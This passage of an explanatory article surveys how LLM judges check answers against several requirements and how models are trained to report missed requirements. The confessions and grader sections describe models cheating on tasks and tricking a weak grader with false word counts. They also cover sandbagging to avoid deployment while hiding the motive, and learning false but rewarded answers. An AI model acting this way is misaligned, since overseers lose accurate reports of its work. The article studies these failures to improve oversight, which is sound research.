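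The sub-checks also made the judge write more, so some of the gain on the first four questions may come from longer reasoning rather than from splitting the question. The gains were largest where the judge had to compare several claims with a document, which is also where it has the most chances to overlook a claim when asked a single question.

The researchers also used the judge's written steps to estimate whether its final verdict was right. One signal was the share of steps that agreed with the verdict. Combined with several other signals, it gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 on three public tests. But in 59% of the errors on one of them, a fact-checking test called FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict. The signal can also mislead when a question has many requirements. If an answer meets nine requirements and fails one, the correct verdict is "no", although nine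 of the ten steps seem to contradict it.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives clearer support for finer judging. It tested models as judges of research agents, which search for evidence and write up what they find. Fine-grained judging detected failures better than one overall judgement, whichever model did the judging. Giving the judge a list of qualities to check also helped when it assessed the finished result, by as much as 33.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benefit was less consistent when the judge read the long record of the agent's work. However, a higher detection rate doesn't show how many sound results the judge would reject.

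### All requirements together or one at a time

A judge can give separate verdicts in one reply or assess each requirement in a separate prompt. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, using instructions that real users had sent to AI assistants. Their test set, RealInstruct, has 302 of these instructions, with an average of 3.5 requirements each. Two small models answered 294 of the instructions, and the judges assessed 982 requirements.

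| Judge | Macro-F1 | F1 on failed requirements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, all together, with reasoning | 72.0 | 48.5 | $4.10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one at a time, no reasoning | 72.6 | 54.8 | $6.50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one at a time, with reasoning | 79.0 | 65.5 | $8.30 |
| First human annotator | 85.1 | 75.9 | $300 |
| Second human annotator | 80.0 | 66.9 | $300 |

When the model reasoned in both cases, separate requests were clearly better at finding failed requirements, but they cost twice as much. The researchers set the reference labels after rechecking cases where the annotators and GPT-4 judges disagreed, which may have helped GPT-4-Turbo a little. Agreement between the two annotators was only 0.44 (1 would be complete agreement), so people don't find these judgements easy either.

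The advantage may be smaller for current models. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran their judges both ways in September 2026 and reached the same main conclusions about accuracy, shared errors and cost.

### False alarms over many checks

The natural rule is to reject an answer if any check fails. As with checks on the steps of a solution, false alarms then add up. If each check wrongly rejects a met requirement with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance that a perfect answer with m requirements gets at least one false alarm is

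1 − (1 − e)^m

| False-alarm rate per check | 3 requirements | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

If each check wrongly rejects 5% of met requirements, 40% of perfect answers to a question with ten requirements will get at least one false alarm. To lower that share to 5%, each check could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of met requirements.

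The 40% figure assumes that the ten checks raise false alarms independently. The share of perfect answers with at least one false alarm would be only 5% if all ten checks raised them on the same answers, and 50% if no answer ever got more than one.

False alarms can also make the overall result look better than it is. Suppose an answer fails one of ten requirements, and the check on that requirement misses it. The other nine checks still have a 37% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If they do, the answer would rightly be rejected, but a user would fix something that was fine.

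Separate checks can still be well worth having, because they are much better at showing what is wrong than a single verdict that is equally reliable on the whole answer. In the hotel example, the single verdict was right 75% of the time, but when it flagged the hotel, the chance that the hotel refused dogs rose to only 16.5%. Five independent checks would be as reliable on the whole answer if each one passed 94% of met requirements and caught 64% of failed ones. If the check on dogs then flagged the hotel, the chance that the hotel refused dogs would be 56%.

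The separate verdicts need that high pass rate. If each of the five checks passed only 75% of met requirements, the rate at which the single verdict passed right answers, 76% of suitable hotels would wrongly fail at least one check.

### Errors that coincide

The judge may also miss several failures together. A judge that rates an answer highly overall may pass it on every requirement, which psychologists call a halo effect in people. Suppose an answer fails two requirements and each check has a 75% chance of detecting the failure. The judge catches at least one failure 94% of the time if its errors are independent, but only 75% of the time if it always misses both or neither. Sending each requirement in its own request is one way to limit this effect.

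Using a different model for some of the checks may not help much, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three language models with two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

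The researchers then simulated a system in which a decision model passes its doubtful cases to a language model. Even with the best cut-off, chosen with hindsight, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. A second judge helps only when it is right and the first is wrong, and there were few such cases.

This experiment measured whether different judges make the same error on the same requirement. The share of perfect answers that get at least one false alarm depends instead on whether one judge's errors cluster within an answer, which the experiment didn't measure.

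### When splitting lowers accuracy

Some fact-checking studies found that splitting a claim into parts helped, and others found that it didn't. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the difference in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during news events and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. People then labelled each smaller claim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted it.

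Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, judged the rumours under several conditions. In one, it got the whole rumour with all the evidence. In another, it got the list of small claims, with all the evidence repeated after each. In a third, each small claim came with only its own evidence. Splitting the rumours improved the results significantly only in the third condition. With the repeated evidence, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse, and the same happened on two other sets of claims, one of them about COVID-19.

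Akhter and colleagues' second condition is that the verdicts on the parts must be reliable, because errors in them carry over to the verdict on the whole. An "unverified" verdict did less damage than a confident wrong one, which is a good reason to let a checker return "unverified" when it can't determine the answer.

To check whether a hotel takes dogs, then, it should be better to give the model the hotel's page about pets than to give it the entire website five times. In this experiment, people picked out the evidence by hand, so the favourable condition shows what splitting can achieve with good evidence. An automatic system would have to find the right page itself and may not do as well.

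### What the list leaves out

Separate checks can't catch a failure to meet a requirement that isn't on the list. Suppose the list for the hotel omits the requirement about dogs, and the other four checks are perfect. Then 66% of the hotels pass, and one in ten of those refuses dogs. A single verdict covers the whole question, so it might catch them, which is a reason to ask for it as well.

A list can also be too coarse. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model treats a statement with several parts as one unit and accepts it on evidence for only some of them. For example, "Has parking and takes dogs" might pass because the website mentions a garage. Splitting the item in two would prevent this. The judges in MCJudgeBench similarly tend to pass partly met requirements.

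Even a complete list doesn't guarantee a good answer. The parts may not fit together, as with the author whose different plays each match one clue. Trying to meet listed requirements can also harm qualities that nobody listed. Ferraz and colleagues saw this when they had a model revise answers to IFEval, a test with artificial requirements that a program can check. In one version, the revised answers met more of the requirements, but a separate judge of overall quality preferred the original 30.9% of the time and the revision 18.2%. With the more natural requests in RealInstruct, the judge preferred the revision more often.

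### Combining the verdicts by logical rules

A program can combine the verdicts on each part into a final one. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, tested this on multiple-choice questions in which every option joins two parts with "and", "or" or "neither … nor", and exactly one option is right. One question is what you would use to write on a whiteboard, with options such as "a marker and chalk" and "a marker and a dry-erase pen".

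In their method, the model never sees a complete option. For each part a, it compares the statement that the part fits the question with the statement that it doesn't, and the software turns this into a score s(a) between 0 and 1. The software then sets each part to true (y = 1) or false (y = 0) so as to maximize

Σ [s(a) × y(a) + (1 − s(a)) × (1 − y(a))], summing over the parts

on the condition that exactly one option comes out as valid.

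Suppose the marker scores 0.9, the pen 0.8 and chalk 0.55, and these two options are the only ones. With a cut-off at 0.5, all three parts count as true and both options look valid, which the condition rules out. Setting chalk to false gives a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.45 = 2.15, and setting the pen to false gives 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.55 = 1.65. The first total is higher, so the software rejects chalk and chooses the marker and the pen.

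The table shows macro-F1 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on questions about a text. The middle column gives the best score from three ordinary prompts that included the complete options.

| Type of option | Complete options | Parts, then rules |
|---|---|---|
| And | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| Or | 65.2 | 82.2 |
| Neither … nor | 15.2 | 73.4 |
| Mixed | 39.2 | 72.1 |
| All | 47.6 | 75.6 |

On a second test, with common-sense questions, the overall score rose from 48.3 to 77.0. Four other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, also improved.

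The method helped least with "and", which is how a list of requirements is joined. For "and", it gained four points on the questions about texts and lost slightly on the common-sense ones. The large gains came from "or" and "neither … nor", which also appear in real questions, such as those about hotels with a pool or a gym, or explorers born in neither England nor Portugal. For such requirements, it seems safer to have the model judge each part and let a program apply the "or" or the "nor".

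Wrong verdicts on the parts can still make the overall result wrong. On the common-sense questions, the model judged 83.0% of the parts correctly, but only 75.8% of the chosen options were right. One wrong verdict can be enough to make an "and" come out wrong, though an "or" may still come out right. The method also uses the fact that exactly one option is valid, which added 3.6 and 2.5 points on the two tests compared with applying the rules to each option separately. A person checking a single free-form answer has no such condition to use, so the doubtful 0.55 for chalk would stay at 0.55.

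### Answering the parts as a check on the whole

A model can also answer the question again in parts and compare the results. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models and 1,433 questions that require several facts. One example is "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" Its parts are which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which capital is furthest north. People had verified that each set of parts was equivalent to the original question.

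The parts helped smaller models find the answer. Qwen2.5-72B went from 31.7% to 58.5% on one set of questions when it received all the parts in one prompt. The strongest models in the study gained little or got worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83.7% to 75.6% on the same set, and GPT-5.1 lost 7.8 points on another set when it answered the parts in separate requests.

But disagreement between the two answers was a good warning sign. The researchers had the model abstain whenever its direct answer and its answer by parts differed, and compared this with asking the model for a single verdict on whether it was sure. This is a rare test of the two approaches on models' own answers. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.1 on six sets of questions. In the last column, the model abstains if either method indicates that it should.

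| Questions | "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| CRAG | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| FRAMES | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mintaka | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Disagreement did better on four of the six sets, and the two methods together did best on five. The methods seem to catch different errors. On CRAG, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Disagreement can't reveal such errors, but the model's output sometimes expressed uncertainty.

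When the strongest models gave two different answers to a question, both were wrong in 67% of cases. Splitting a question can't supply a fact that the model never learned. A disagreement is therefore a reason to abstain or look something up, not to adopt the second answer. It also doesn't show which requirement failed, because the method compares only the final answers. Someone would have to read the parts to find where the two attempts diverge.

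### Do separate verdicts lead to better revisions?

Ferraz and colleagues built a loop of critique and revision like Self-Refine, but their critic judges the answer against each item in a list of requirements. If the answer fails any of them, the model revises it, up to ten times. Unlike a restart from the faulty step, revision can add something the first answer never addressed.

The experiment tested Mistral 7B, a small model now long out of date, on RealInstruct. The baseline was a prompt reminding the model to follow all the constraints. The trained critic was a copy of Mistral that had learned from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts.

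| List | Critic | Answers meeting every requirement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76.8% | |
| Mistral's | Mistral | 75.2% | −1.6 |
| Mistral's | Trained | 80.5% | +3.7 |
| Verified by people | Mistral | 78.5% | +1.7 |
| Verified by people | Trained | 82.4% | +5.6 |
| Verified by people | GPT-4-Turbo | 93.7% | +16.9 |

The paper reports the gains of 3.7, 5.6 and 16.9 points as relative improvements of 4.8%, 7.3% and 22%. A better critic helped more than a better list. When Mistral both wrote the list and judged its own answers, the loop made the answers worse, so separate checks did not make up for poor judging by the model.

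The last row exaggerates what good criticism can do, because the model kept revising until GPT-4-Turbo approved the answer, and GPT-4-Turbo also graded the final answers. The trained critic had learned from GPT-4-Turbo too, so its gains may also be inflated. On IFEval, which is graded by a program, the trained critic added 0.7 points with Mistral's list and 4.8 with the correct one, and GPT-4 as critic added 8.1. Those gains are smaller but more credible. All these figures are for whichever number of rounds worked best, which also inflates them slightly.

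### Cost

Judging each requirement in a separate request takes more calls, but each call can be cheap. According to Rao and Callison-Burch's figures, about 5,000 verdicts cost 6 cents with Jev, which judges all the requirements of an answer in one request and gives a probability for each. With one request per requirement, they cost about $1.80 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Answering a question again in parts is more expensive relative to the original answer. In tests by Madhwal and colleagues, it raised total token use to 5.6–5.9 times that of a direct answer, compared with 1.26 times for asking the model whether it was sure.

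Following up false alarms can easily cost more than the checks. At the prices for Luna and Gemini, checking 1,000 perfect answers against ten requirements each would cost between $4 and $41. If each check had a 5% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, someone would then have to review about 400 of those answers.

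## Can models be trained to report which requirement they missed?

When Mistral 7B listed the requirements itself, Ferraz and colleagues improved its answers only if the critic had learned from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. So a model can learn to find missed requirements to some extent, but most training doesn't teach this because it rewards only the final answer.

### One reward for the whole answer

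In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. When a question has a known answer, the reward is usually 1 if a program finds that the final answer matches it and 0 if not. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

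Suppose a model suggests eight hotels, and two of them meet all five requirements. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. A hotel that fails only the dog requirement gets −0.58, the same as a hotel that fails all five, and even a true sentence about its parking becomes less likely. If all eight hotels are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

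A finer reward solves part of the problem. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses the share of requirements that an answer meets as the reward. The hotel that fails on everything gets 0, while the hotel that refuses dogs and a hotel without parking both get 0.8. Over thousands of answers, a model can still learn to meet a requirement that it often misses, because answers that meet it score higher on average, but it doesn't necessarily learn to report whether it met the requirement.

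*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found that a model can get better at following constraints while getting worse at listing them. Fine-tuning a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing these constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model had to recall the constraints from its training, so the result may not apply to requirements stated in the question.

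### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the report separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a further message asks it for a "confession". In this report, the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. The confession therefore gives a separate verdict on each requirement, as a requirement-by-requirement check does.

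A second model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessments are accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score trains only the report and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps that reward and gets more reward for reporting the cheating. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added this step in 25% of the training.

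In one example, the user asks for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. GPT-5 Thinking writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts are wrong. In OpenAI's English translation, the first sentence has 11 words. In its report, the model then marks the description of the sport as done and the word counts as failed.

OpenAI tested the reports on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating, hallucination and ignoring instructions. On average, the model failed to comply and didn't report it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of failures that went unreported depends on how often the model failed. It would be 11% if the model failed in 40% of cases, and 44% if it failed in 10%.

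*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reports before and after a newer round of this training. When the model had behaved well, its reports changed little. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to list the behaviour as a failed objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. This looks more like an improvement in thoroughness than an end to lying.

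Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Its reports often mentioned the wrong answers but not that it gave them to avoid passing that score.

Each test in this comparison covered one kind of bad behaviour, and a judge checked whether the report mentioned it. The results therefore don't show how accurate the reports are on every item in a list of ordinary requirements.

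OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept because the experiments used relatively little data and computation. Confessions also don't prevent failures. Barak and colleagues add that the fixed format may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which a model's written reasoning might reveal. In many of their tests, a monitor that read the report did worse than one that read the reasoning. However, several of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which a report on compliance may not cover.

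Another concern is that training a model to report missed requirements could change its answers, since the same model produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by using a small set of additional weights for honest reporting, which the software switches off while the model answers.

### Naming the faults in a proof

A confession covers the requirements of a task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to report faults in its reasoning, such as wrong or missing steps in a mathematical proof. Most of the problems had only one requirement, a complete and rigorous proof, so the reports provide little evidence about questions with several requirements.

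The researchers first trained a verifier to describe the faults in a proof and give it a score: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

provided the verifier used the required format. This reward ignores the description of the faults. Suppose a proof divides by zero in step 5, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that complains about an imaginary gap in step 2 and also gives it 0 gets the full reward. Anyone who followed its report would repair step 2 and leave the real error in place.

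Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' scores again to train the model to carry out a second check, which assesses whether the faults listed in the report exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the result of this check, so the complaint about step 2 would receive no reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. However, the same checker provided both the reward and the measure of quality, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write reports that this checker scores more highly.

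The model that writes the proofs also needed training to assess them. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They gave it the reward

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the self-assessment)

where s is now the verifier's score and s′ the model's own. The table applies the formula to several cases, with a quality of 1 if the reported faults are real and 0 if they are invented.

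| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Gives it 1, with good reasons | 1.00 |
| Rigorous | Gives it 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Gives it 0.5 and names real faults | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Gives it 1 | 0.50 at most |
| Fatal error | Gives it 0 and names real faults | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Gives it 0 and invents faults | 0 |
| Fatal error | Gives it 1 | 0 |

A model that writes a fatally flawed proof gets more reward if it identifies the real flaw, but never as much as it would get for a sound proof.

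Experts supplied the first labels, and models supplied them in the last two rounds of training. The software had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used the second check to confirm the faults the verifier reported. If the check confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof was labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every analysis missed an error, the proof would enter the training data labelled as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept that error.

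The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It wrote and checked many proofs for each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, so these results don't show how much the training in self-assessment contributed. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

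### Training on the verdict alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used a simpler report. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models only to judge whether their own answers to maths problems were right as a whole. A program labelled each answer by comparing it with the known solution. Each batch contained as many right answers as wrong ones, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

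The table compares this with ordinary training on final answers. The first three columns of results show the percentage of another model's solutions that each model judged correctly, and the last three show its average accuracy on six maths tests. "Alternating" means the model trained on both tasks in turn.

| Model size | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to answer | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to answer | Solving: trained to judge | Solving: alternating |
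|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer doesn't teach a model to judge. That fits the two smaller models, but the largest one judged nearly as well after training on answers alone as after training on verdicts. The difference might disappear in still larger models, which the study didn't include.

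Training on verdicts made the models about as good at solving problems as training on answers did. The models trained on verdicts also wrote shorter solutions. For the largest model, the average was 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. Chen and colleagues then planted mistakes in partly written solutions and had models continue the solutions. The model trained on verdicts recovered more often, although its training had never indicated where an error was.

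### Restarting from a step that the model names

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Samanta and colleagues trained models using restarts like those in Thought-ICS. When an attempt fails, the model identifies the first faulty step, and the software keeps everything before it. The model then writes four new continuations, and a program checks their final answers, so nobody has to label the steps.

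Suppose the model names step 4, and one of the four continuations reaches the right answer. The advantage formula gives the successful continuation +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. All four share steps 1 to 3, so those steps can't have caused the difference, and training doesn't change their probabilities. This avoids penalizing good steps for a later mistake, as long as the model named the right step.

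Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. Their method did best on seven sets with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The gains were uneven. On olympiad problems like those it was trained on, Qwen2.5-14B got 25.5% right, compared with 25.0% after GRPO and 26.0% before training. On questions that require several pieces of everyday knowledge, it got 74.9%, compared with 69.5% after GRPO. On physics questions, it got 45.5%, compared with 26.9%, but results varied widely across the three training runs.

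Restarting from random steps did about as well as GRPO, so naming the step seems to matter. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 judged about half of the named steps to be at or before the first error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the model named a later step.

However, the model gets no reward for naming the right step. The method uses the model's reports to improve its answers but doesn't train it to write better reports.

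*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does reward the assessment itself. It trains models that search for information, and the reward for a self-assessment depends on whether the answer was right before and after it. The total reward is

R = (reward for the final answer) × α^(n − 1) + λ × (reward for the assessments)

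where n is the number of assessments, α is a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the second part. If α is 0.9, a right answer after three assessments earns 0.81 for the first part, which discourages constant checking. The second part depends on changes in the whole answer, so an assessment could earn a reward without identifying the right fault, if the new attempt happened to succeed.

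### Do models learn to please the grader?

Training makes a model better at earning rewards, and a report may earn a reward without being true. This is a serious objection because judges often miss failed requirements, so a false "requirement met" could earn the same reward as a true one. A grader that doesn't check a report's content could also accept a made-up failure, such as the imaginary gap in step 2.

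In *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026), Bottman and Oblomkov studied when this happens. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" always earns a reward b, even when the function is buggy. A confirmed bug earns a reward r.

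Suppose the model's evidence of a bug holds up with probability p. On a buggy program, reporting the bug earns p × r on average, while "correct" earns b for certain. Reporting the bug therefore pays more only if

p × r / b > 1

With p = 0.7 and b = 1, r must be above 1.43. In seven experimental settings, including logic puzzles and school maths, no training run above this threshold ended with a model that nearly always gave the false but safe answer, while many runs below it did. Some runs slightly below it recovered because the model got better at finding valid evidence during training, which raised p.

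A much larger reward for bugs caused the opposite problem. When p × r / b was 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. Too large a reward for reported failures can therefore produce false alarms. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately did not check verdicts of "correct", but a judge that can't tell whether a requirement was met creates a similar incentive.

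In one of the logic settings, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the truth from the internal numbers of a model that had learned to give false answers. But Lu found that the internal signal matched the model's verdict even when the verdict was wrong. This may be because Lu's models had made mistakes, while Bottman and Oblomkov's model had learned to give answers that earned more reward.

The best evidence against the objection comes from OpenAI, where Barak and colleagues argue that a true report of a failure is usually easier to defend than a false denial. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false report might also trick its grader half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and if the grader accepts that true report more than half the time,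 reporting truthfully earns more reward on average than lying.

The researchers trained a model on tasks that required a set number of words per sentence. A weaker model that was poor at counting graded both the answers and the reports. The model learned to trick the grader by writing false word counts after its sentences. The grader caught fewer and fewer of the failed answers, but the share of failures the model reported rose to nearly 100%. The reports were also accurate when the answer did comply, so the model hadn't just learned to report a failure every time.

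This shows that a weak grader doesn't have to ruin the reports. But it is only one task, and anyone can count the words in a sentence to check whether there are 12. It is harder to point to evidence that a text isn't polite enough.

A model's honesty may also depend on what it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this by giving models from OpenAI's o3 line different beliefs about the grader. A model from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, far less often than when it believed that the grader rewarded completing the task. A request for a confession should therefore encourage honesty, since a confession is rewarded only for being honest. The same model might report less honestly if it expected a higher score for reporting no missed requirements.

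Even an honest model can report only the failures it detects. According to OpenAI, nearly all the unreported failures in its tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its mistake. A model also can't detect a falsehood it has learned, and a grader that has learned the same falsehood may reward a report that repeats it. Expert scores or known answers can correct such errors during training, but they exist for only some questions.
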